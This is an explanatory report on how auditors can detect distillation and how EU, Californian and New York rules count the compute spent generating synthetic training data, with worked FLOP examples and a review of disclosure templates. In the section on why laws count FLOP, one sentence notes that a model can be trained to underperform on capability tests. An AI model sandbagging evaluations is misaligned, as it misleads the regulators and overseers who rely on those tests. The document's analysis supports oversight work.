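# Detecting distillation and documenting synthetic training data for compute reporting

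## Distillation, synthetic data and the compute figure

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. These outputs are a form of synthetic data. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, uses that term for any training data that another AI model generated at least in part.

Distillation complicates regulators' use of compute figures. Some rules classify AI models by the computation used to make them, on the theory that more computation produces more ability. A student model can gain ability with less computation of its own because it learns from a teacher that has already been trained. If a rule counts only the student's training run, the figure may understate what the model can do. Counting the teacher's work as well requires finding out whether there was a teacher,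 which model it was, and how much data it generated.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

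Training starts from random weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that fix the model's behaviour. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the loop: run the model over real text, compare its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjust the weights so that the real text becomes more likely. The penalty at each token is its surprisal,

$$-\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

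where $x_t$ is the true token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A true token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave probability 1/100 costs about 6.6 bits. The average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Log-likelihood is the same information with the sign reversed: a high log-likelihood means that the model gave the text a high probability. Perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes as a common yardstick for AI developers, expresses the average on another scale.

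This first stage, pretraining, runs over a very large body of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which repeats the next-token procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Synthetic data can enter at any stage, but distillation, as the term is commonly used today, mostly happens in fine-tuning.

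### How a developer distils

A developer usually collects or writes prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the developer also wants its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before the final answer. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning those traces. Developers then turned more often to models with downloadable weights, which give the full trace, or to prompts that elicit the hidden working.

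In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports distilling its large reasoning model, R1, into several smaller ones. One of them began as Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and was fine-tuned on 800,000 curated examples, according to the model card cited in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025).

Example counts are a poor guide to how much text a teacher generated, though. By Lambert's approximate figures, Stanford Alpaca, an early public dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. OpenThoughts 3 had about 23 times as many prompts but 1,000 times as many tokens, because reasoning traces are long.

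"Distillation" also has an older, narrower meaning, in which the student trains to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each position. It therefore learns from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token, as well as from the token the teacher chose. These distributions, known as soft labels, carry more information per token than text does, but the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, and the two models normally have to share a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens). Lambert cites this as part of the reason the technique thrives within a single laboratory's model family. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token. An auditor who searched that student's training data for teacher-written text could find none, even though the teacher's scores shaped the whole training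 run.

Who owns the teacher model matters as much as the technique. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), which accuses three rivals of covertly collecting outputs from Anthropic's models, notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The teacher can also be an earlier stage of the same model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1's training as making heavy use of synthetic data from previous stages of its own pipeline, probably after heavy filtering. A developer could, in principle, measure the compute used by its own teacher, because it ran the computation on hardware it controls. If it buys answers from another company, it knows how many tokens it received but usually not the size of the model that generated them, so it cannot work out how much compute they required.

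### Why laws count FLOP

These rules measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. This presumption brings extra duties, including notifying the European Commission and assessing systemic risks.

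A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gives the standard arithmetic. Let $N$ be the number of parameters (weights) active for each token. Computing the next-token probabilities, a forward pass, takes about $2N$ FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about $4N$ more. Over $D$ training tokens the total is

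$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, within about 6 per cent of a more detailed calculation. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. The two methods can differ by a factor of two, so the measurement error may be larger than a small correction for synthetic data.

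One reason to use a compute figure is that larger training runs have, on the whole, produced models that predict text better and can do more. Erben and colleagues also point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that outsiders can check it against hardware use without seeing the model's design, and that it tracks cost, so a threshold applies to the richest developers. Tests of a model's abilities are possible only once the model exists, and a developer can train it to underperform on them.

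Compute is becoming less closely linked to ability, partly because of distillation. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Better algorithms also weaken the link. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting post-training, according to company statements relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The JRC study still calls compute the best proxy available before deployment, and recommends using it to identify the most advanced models at a given time rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

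### The three costs of synthetic data

The JRC study lists three uses of compute for synthetic data: training the teacher, running the teacher to generate the data, and training the student on the result. Text written by people requires compute only for training on it.

The student's training run belongs in the compute figure under any interpretation. The teacher's training is the hardest to assign, since one teacher may serve millions of users and supply data for many students. Adding all of the teacher's training compute to each student's figure would count the same operations many times, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out what fraction of a teacher's training contributed to the quality of a particular dataset.

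EU rules can bring generation compute into the student's figure. Each generated token takes roughly one forward pass, or about $2N$ FLOP, where $N$ is now the teacher's active parameters. A hypothetical teacher with 300 billion active parameters would use about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens, the size of OpenThoughts 3. A student with 10 billion parameters would use $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for one pass of training on them. Generation takes ten times as much compute as training here, but still less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. It matters more at the scale of pretraining. With 5 trillion synthetic tokens, training the student takes $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far below the threshold, while generation takes $3 \times 10^{24}$.

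Both generation figures apply only if the developer kept everything the teacher produced, which is rarely the case. Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and keep the best, a practice known as rejection sampling. The JRC study compares a developer who generates 10 responses and selects one with another who generates 100 and selects the top 1 per cent. Both could end up with the same training example, but the second would use ten times as much compute to generate it. If the hypothetical developer above kept one token in ten, generation compute for the large dataset would rise to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, three times the threshold. Neither the finished dataset nor the student contains a record of how many samples the developer threw away.

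Erben and colleagues prefer to leave most of this compute out of the figure. Under their proposed test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They count soft-label distillation but exclude stored synthetic text, because any developer can reuse it for another model, much like a dataset that people wrote. They concede that a recital of the AI Act points the other way, since it names synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. They also warn that it is difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic text and guess which model generated it.

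### Why copying leaves traces

The mathematics of training gives an auditor some reason for hope. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution over possible texts and $p$ for the student's. The student's expected loss on text sampled from the teacher is the cross-entropy $H(q,p)$, which, as Lambert derives, splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the teacher's own randomness, which no change to the student affects. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Lowering the student's loss on teacher text therefore moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, even if the developer does not intend to copy the teacher. Because the loss covers every token, a developer who cares only about correct algebra also trains the student on the teacher's usual transitions, layout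 and way of opening an answer. After such training, the student should assign teacher-like text a higher log-likelihood than before and should tend to write more like the teacher.

The strength of the trace depends on what else the developer did. Filtering and rewriting the teacher's outputs move the training target away from the teacher's raw distribution, and later training on other data can change the student's distribution.

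Even a blatant trace may not be evidence of deliberate distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which DeepSeek-R1, responding to a prompt built around a science-fiction story, described itself as an AI developed by OpenAI. But according to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

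AI text is becoming more common in web crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive commonly used for training. After correcting for the errors of its AI-text detectors, it estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones, so a developer's exposure to AI text depends partly on which sites it uses. These are shares of pages, not of words, and developers filter a crawl before training on it, so the AI-written fraction of a training set could be quite different. Even so, a developer that trains on recent web text will almost certainly take in some AI output,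 from an unknown mixture of models, even if it never queries another company's model.

The two routes differ greatly for the compute figure. A developer who commissioned a billion tokens from a teacher caused the compute used to generate them, while one who scraped the same tokens from public pages did not, even though the student may carry similar traces. Public synthetic datasets fall in between, because the developer chose them knowingly but somebody else ran the teachers. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, and Erben and colleagues note that many of them were closed models whose compute use was undisclosed.

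### What an auditor can get at

How well an auditor can separate these cases depends on access. Published documents, such as technical reports and model cards, show what the developer has chosen to declare, which the auditor can check against outside evidence. Anyone who can prompt the model can collect its answers and compare their wording, habits and mistakes with those of candidate teachers. Some services also return token probabilities, which let the auditor measure the probability the student assigns to a given teacher's text, including text it would seldom generate itself. With the weights, the auditor can run any of these tests without the developer's cooperation, and earlier versions of the model provide a baseline that can show which stage of training moved the student towards a teacher. Internal records, including generation logs, data inventories and bills from other companies,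 show most directly how many samples the developer requested, kept and discarded. Few outsiders have had access that deep, though Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

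## What an auditor has to establish

The most detailed rule for counting synthetic data in a compute figure is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. However, the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it confirms in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, the annex is therefore the rule for developers ("providers" in the Act) to follow.

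An auditor should cite the official copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, which is available in 24 languages from the guidelines' web page. The Swedish version of that page still offered the same documents in late August 2026. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines whenever experience or technology calls for it, so the page is worth checking again before an audit. Cross-references in the English text are off by three, giving paragraphs 115 and 116 for definitions that are in 118 and 119. A citation is therefore safer if it includes the annex heading, A.1, with the paragraph number.

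### The counting rule

The annex uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. To decide whether a model has crossed the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, a developer needs the cumulative figure, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Compute spent generating synthetic data counts only toward the cumulative figure, so a developer checking whether a language model has passed $10^{23}$ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats it as general-purpose, can leave out the teacher's compute.

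Under paragraph 120, a developer that trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it later discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the forward passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to arrive at the 10.

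Paragraphs 119 to 122 sort the main kinds of compute as follows.

| Compute spent on | In the cumulative figure? |
|---|---|
| Updating the student's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merged into the student or started it from | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Experiments in generating synthetic data that failed | No |
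| Training the teacher | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |

The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute count because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. It also excludes failed experiments because they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

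Developers may estimate the total by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They should make a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins and then track the total throughout the model's life. Generating synthetic data for post-training months later can therefore push a model over the threshold, even if an honest first estimate put it below. A developer that notifies the Commission gives the figure to two significant digits and describes its estimation method.

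### Whether a student inherits its teacher's compute

While the Commission was drafting, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe complained in its *GPAI Consultation* that it was unclear how far distillation counted towards the limit. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that, by the institute's account, exists specifically to train smaller ones.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the final text but still gets this at least partly wrong. It says that anyone who distils or quantises a model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP must take the original model's FLOP into account. (Quantising means storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run.) If that were right, the teacher's whole training run would count towards the compute of every student of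 a large teacher, and an auditor who had identified a teacher above $10^{25}$ FLOP could stop there.

The firm cites no paragraph for this. Paragraph 121 partly supports it, since a developer who starts from existing weights, or merges them into a new model, adds the compute that trained those weights. The advice therefore fits a quantised model, which is made from the original's weights, but not a student that learned only from a teacher's outputs. Under paragraph 122, a developer need not include the compute that trained the "parent model(s) used in distillation", whether or not the parent and the student count as the same model.

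The misreading may come from paragraph 23, which concerns where one model ends and another begins. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur this boundary, then treats everything a developer does downstream of a large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. A company that distils its own large model into a small one may therefore still have a single model in law, with the duties attached to it. This rule concerns which model the duties attach to, not how to add up FLOP, and the Commission applies different considerations when another company modifies the model. The Commission also leaves open whether a small student trained from random weights is "downstream" of its teacher's pre-training run.

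A teacher's training compute therefore counts toward a student's cumulative total if the student is built on the teacher's weights, and perhaps if the single-lifecycle rule applies within one company's model family, but not because the student was trained on the teacher's outputs. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics-focused version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 examples generated by R1. The cumulative figure would include Alibaba's compute for training the Qwen model, because DeepSeek built on its weights, but would exclude the compute for training R1. The compute R1 used to generate the examples would count only if they were not publicly accessible.

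### Five questions of fact

For a student model under audit, the rule comes down to five questions:

1. Did the developer train the student on synthetic data?
2. Which model generated the data?
3. Was the data publicly accessible?
4. How much did the teacher generate?
5. How much of that did the developer discard?

The calculation needs only the total amount of data generated, but the auditor asks about discarded data separately because most of the evidence outside the developer's records concerns the data it kept.

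Synthetic data counts only if it went into the model under audit, so a batch that the developer tried in a small trial run and then dropped doesn't count. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, is harder to classify because paragraph 120 is about generating data. The Commission's general rule still seems to cover the teacher's forward passes, because the scores shape the student's abilities. Erben and colleagues reach a similar result under their own framework, where they would count the compute for running a frozen teacher, but not for training it, if its signals are useful only to the model in training.

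The teacher's identity matters because the compute per token depends on the teacher's size. Paragraph 120 makes no exception for another company's teacher, so a developer who bought answers from a closed service would have to estimate the teacher's size and explain the approximation in any notification. Identifying the teacher may also reveal that the teacher and student share weights, in which case far more compute counts under paragraph 121.

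"Publicly accessible" is the weakest point in the wording. The Commission does not define it or specify when the data has to be public. A developer could train on private data, post the dataset just before release, and claim the exclusion. The Commission's reason for excluding public data fits a developer who scraped the text and cannot know what generated it. It makes little sense for a developer who ran the teacher and has the logs, yet the exclusion seems to cover both. It also seems to cover the discarded samples, even if nobody outside the company saw them, because paragraph 120 applies only when the data used for training is private. An auditor should at least find out when the dataset became available and who could download it.

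An auditor needs a count of all the tokens the teacher generated, including any reasoning traces that the developer removed before training. Processing the prompts also takes compute. This adds little when the prompts are short questions with long answers, but it roughly doubles the compute when the developer used the teacher to rewrite web pages, because the teacher then processed roughly as many prompt tokens as it generated.

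An auditor has to establish why a developer deleted synthetic data, because the compute used to generate it counts if the data were rejected samples but not if they came from a failed experiment. A developer who generates ten answers to every question and keeps one is selecting, so the nine rejected answers count. One who generates a trillion tokens of synthetic dialogue, finds that they do not help and deletes them all has run a failed experiment. The case is harder if the developer keeps 1 per cent of the dialogue for the final training set. On the Commission's reasoning, the other 99 per cent should count if the developer had to generate it to obtain the 1 per cent, which depends on how the developer chose what to keep. Because the "failed experiment" label lowers the reported figure, an auditor would want to see records from the time of the decision, not an explanation written afterwards.

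### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. The annex uses the same approximation as the JRC study, writing $P$ for the number of parameters:

$$6PD = 6 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 2.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Of those 15 trillion training tokens, 3 trillion are synthetic. The developer selected them from a larger pool, also of 15 trillion tokens, that a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated. At about $2P$ FLOP per token, and ignoring prompts, the teacher used

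$$2 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{12}) = 2.4 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

on the tokens that the developer kept, and five times as much, $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, on the whole pool.

| Status of the synthetic data | Generation compute counted | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly accessible | 0 | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Private, counting only the kept samples | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
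| Private, counting the discarded samples too | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.47 \times 10^{25}$ |

Only the last total is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and it is the correct one under the annex if the data is private. An auditor who could measure the training set but had no record of the rejected samples would calculate the middle total and wrongly conclude that the model was well under the limit. The student has the same weights in all three cases, so no test on the model could tell the cases apart.

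An auditor therefore cannot determine the compute figure from a yes-or-no finding of distillation. The finding would be the same if the developer had taken only 10 billion private tokens from the same teacher and discarded none. Generating those tokens would take $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the student's own training compute, which would not change the figure once the developer rounded it to two digits.

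The result also depends on the other answers. With everything else as above, the total passes $10^{25}$ once the teacher has generated about 9.1 trillion tokens, so the student stays below the threshold if the developer kept more than about a third of the output. The teacher's size matters just as much. If the auditor had identified the wrong model as the teacher and the real one had 200 billion active parameters, the total including discarded output would be $8.7 \times 10^{24}$, which is also below the threshold.

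The 30 per cent margin roughly indicates how precise the answers need to be. For a reported figure of $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the margin is about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which this teacher would use to generate a trillion tokens. A smaller omission would be hard to distinguish from ordinary estimation error, but the Commission allows the margin because compute is hard to estimate, and the margin does not permit developers to leave out compute they know about. The margin matters more near the threshold. A reported figure between about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could be within the margin and still be on the wrong side of $10^{25}$. The example's $1.47 \times 10^{25}$ is just outside that range.

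Generation on this scale should at least be hard to hide from someone with access to the developer's hardware records. In its sample calculations, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of that. At this rate, the teacher in the example would need about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for four weeks. Real generation often uses chips less efficiently than training does, which would increase the number of chip-hours.

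These five questions are specific to the EU's way of counting. California's SB 53 applies from $10^{26}$ operations and counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It has no express rule on synthetic data, so an auditor there would first have to settle whether the compute used to generate it counts. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covered some models distilled from a frontier model when the legislature passed it in 2025, which made the teacher model's identity matter more than the number of tokens. The state has since amended the act, so an auditor should check that clause against the amended text.

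### The dispute over counting generation

Erben and colleagues argue against counting most generation compute in the figure, because rejection rates vary and developers can reuse stored data. They also want the rules to favour neither companies that buy synthetic data nor companies that make their own.

The JRC paper supports counting generation compute in some cases, such as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. The program used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP to generate each move and about $10^{11}$ to train on it, so generation accounted for nearly all the compute. The paper would count that compute because the positions were tailored to the program's current skill and would lose much of their value for training a different one. Its test is whether the data depends on the model being trained, whereas the Commission's test is whether the data is public.

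A shorter and blunter objection appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper without a named author. Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent it to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register. That was a month after the Commission's public consultation closed, but a week before the Commission presented a version of the guidelines to the member states.

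Microsoft asked for the tracking requirement to be removed. It argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture, because a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to be included. It also said that isolating the compute used to generate the portions that are included is technically infeasible.

The Commission kept the requirement. The annex doesn't reply to the critics point by point, but its reasoning addresses some of their objections. Recital 111 of the Act mentions synthetic data generation, which limited the Commission's room to leave it out entirely. Counting discarded samples also means that developers have less to isolate. A developer that trained on a tenth of a pool counts the whole pool, provided it needed the rest to make the selection. The exclusions for public data and failed experiments, together with the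 30 per cent margin, resolve some of the hardest cases.

The argument from variable rejection rates is strong when an outsider has only the finished dataset and must work backwards from it, but much weaker when a developer ran the teacher on its own chips and could have recorded the tokens or chip-hours as it went. Microsoft's claim of infeasibility is likewise persuasive for old datasets of mixed origin and for answers bought from other companies, but less so for a generation run that the developer planned and paid for.

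Reuse is harder to account for. If the developer in the example trained a second student on the same 3 trillion tokens, the full $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would apparently count toward that student's figure too, since the annex has no rule for dividing it between them. That is defensible if the figure is meant to indicate each model's capabilities, and paragraph 121 has the same effect for two models built on the same weights. But a company that bought the private dataset would need to know how much data the seller had discarded, which the seller may not have recorded or may not want to share.

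Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP, as did Microsoft's paper. The 30-billion-parameter student would then be below it on any of the three counts, and its teacher would have to generate about eight times as many tokens to put the student over the threshold.

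## What developers must declare, and what they have declared

An auditor can begin with the developer's existing documents. In the EU, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market must publish a summary of its training content and, with some exceptions, keep a longer technical file for regulators. California also requires a public statement. These documents can show that a student model was trained with a teacher, and sometimes identify the teacher. None of these rules requires the developer to state how many tokens the teacher generated.

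### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary. Developers must use it for both open-weight and closed models, and must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, so an older teacher model may not have one yet.

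Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that the developer created, or had someone else create, to train the model directly on another model's outputs. The Commission gives distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning as the main cases. The developer must:

- state whether it used such data, and whether the data was text, images, audio or video;
- name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, with links to their summaries where available;
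- provide information about any other models that generated it, including its own unreleased ones.

Developers may have to disclose little about an unreleased teacher. The Commission wants a general description of the teacher's training data, if the developer knows it, but only as far as needed to let copyright holders and others exercise their rights or to prevent evasion of the other sections. Without the provision on evasion, a developer could train a private model on books it would rather not declare, distil it, and list only synthetic data for the student. The Commission also hopes that declaring distillation will help companies see how others have used their models. It does not mention compute as a reason for the section.

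That may be why section 2.5 and the rule for counting compute cover different things. Public synthetic datasets belong in section 2.1, which fits the counting rule's exclusion for public data. But the developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind. OpenThoughts 3 has 10 billion tokens, which would be 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token public corpus, so a developer could cover it in a general description without naming it.

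A private synthetic dataset that the developer bought ready-made belongs in section 2.2.2, because nobody created it on the developer's behalf. The developer names the dataset only if its use is already publicly known, and there is no field for the teacher model. The counting rule applies whether or not the data was created on the developer's behalf, so the compute the seller used to generate it would still count towards the student model's compute figure.

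Section 2.5 also leaves out AI models that developers use to "clean or enrich" data, for example by writing descriptions of images. A developer who had a teacher model rewrite a trillion tokens of web pages might regard that as enrichment and answer "No". But the rewritten pages would ordinarily be called synthetic data, and the teacher's forward passes would probably count toward the compute figure. Readers therefore can't tell from a "No" in section 2.5 whether the figure should include generation compute.

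In section 1.2, the developer must name any model already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make this one. If the developer reported compute only for its own training run, a named base model can justify a large correction to include the compute used to train that base model.

### Three ranges for the size of the data

The developer ticks one of three boxes for the total amount of text from all sources: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission also asks for the size after pre-processing, which excludes any samples the developer had already discarded.

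Suppose a developer ticks the middle box, and an auditor somehow knows that all the text came from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. At $2N$ FLOP per token, the teacher's compute lies between

$$2 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and

$$2 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} = 8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The upper figure is ten thousand times the lower one. The lower figure is too small to affect a rounded total, while the upper is four-fifths of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, without counting the student's own training. In practice the range is even wider, because the synthetic share of the text could be close to zero, the top box has no upper limit, and the upper figure would rise to $4 \times 10^{25}$ if the developer kept only one generated token in five.

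The lowest box is more useful. If the whole training set has fewer than a billion tokens, this teacher used less than $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to generate the tokens that the developer kept. Even if the developer discarded 999 tokens for every one it kept, the total would stay below $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 8 per cent of the $10^{25}$ threshold. An auditor could reasonably stop there unless the reported figure was already close to the threshold.

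Developers may give a more exact size if they wish. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the official template should have required precise figures instead of accepting broad ranges.

### The technical file

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the type and provenance of the data used, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. It must also include the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. The annex doesn't mention synthetic data by name.

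The Model Documentation Form is more explicit. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Developers who use the form describe the models and methods that generated their synthetic data, and report how much compute they used for training and how they measured it.

An auditor should read that last field closely, since a single total doesn't show whether the developer counted the compute used to generate data. If the method is $6ND$, with the student's own parameters and training tokens, the developer left generation out. If the developer also answered "Yes" to the question about synthetic data, the auditor has good reason to ask for a new calculation. The auditor would still have to request the numbers it needs, tokens generated and tokens discarded, separately.

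Some developers have no such file, because the Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. The presumption of systemic risk depends on cumulative training compute, which makes the exemption somewhat circular. A developer who wrongly omits generation compute can fall below the threshold and so escape the duty to keep the file that would have exposed the omission. The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student, which crosses the threshold only once generation counts, could be wrongly exempted in this way if its developer released it openly. The public summary is still compulsory for such a model, so section 2.5 is important there even though it has few fields.

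### California's statement

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The last of the summary's twelve items is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer may add what the synthetic data was for, but doesn't have to name any teacher model.

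Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) shows how little a completed statement can contain. Under the first item, the company lists proprietary datasets generated using "synthetic distilled data", which is a fairly plain admission of distillation. Under the twelfth, it says it uses synthetic data to augment data, fill gaps in training, improve safety and performance, and enable abilities such as reasoning and tool use. The statement does not identify the teacher model or give the amount of synthetic data.

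Inflection AI estimates the total size of its datasets at 4 to 5 petabytes, mostly text. Plain English text takes about four bytes per token, so 4 petabytes would be about a quadrillion tokens, a hundred times the start of the EU's top range. Inflection AI is unlikely to have trained on that much text. The figure more likely describes raw or stored data, and using it in a compute formula would be a mistake.

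| Fact to establish | EU public summary | EU technical file | California statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of synthetic data | Yes | Yes, in the Code's form | Yes |
| Identity of the teacher | Name if on the market, otherwise a description | Yes, in the Code's form | No |
| Public or private data | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Tokens generated | No | No separate entry | No |
| Tokens discarded | No | No separate entry | No |

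### The case for secrecy

The usual argument against asking developers to declare more is that a data recipe is a trade secret. A rival could copy the result without paying for the experiments that led to it if it knew the proportions of the training mixture, the teacher model used for each part and the share of samples kept after filtering.

The European Commission accepted much of this. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore set a different level of detail for each source. It required the most for public datasets, because that information is already public, and little for licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. For synthetic data, it required the names of the teacher models, or information about them if they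 are not on the market. It chose not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect developers' methods for curating data and training models.

That seems a fair balance for a document that competitors will read, since a rejection rate, for instance, reveals something about how strict a developer's filter is. The trade-secret argument is much weaker against a confidential request from a regulator, and the compute calculation requires only a few totals, not the prompts or the filter itself. Developers may also have motives other than protecting trade secrets. If the teacher model belongs to a competitor whose terms of service forbid training on its outputs, naming it could amount to admitting a breach of contract.

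### How many summaries exist

For the first year, large developers mostly ignored the public summary. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a data sheet for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but was not presented as a summary. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the summary, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

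To grade what they found, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 questions, 28 of them on synthetic data and other remaining sources. One person scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checked the scores. More important questions carried more weight. The scores combine into one percentage for transparency, meaning how clearly and completely the developer gave the required information, and another for usefulness, meaning whether a reader could act on it.

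| Model | Developer | Whole summary: transparency / usefulness | Synthetic and other data: transparency / usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93 / 97 | 100 / not applicable |
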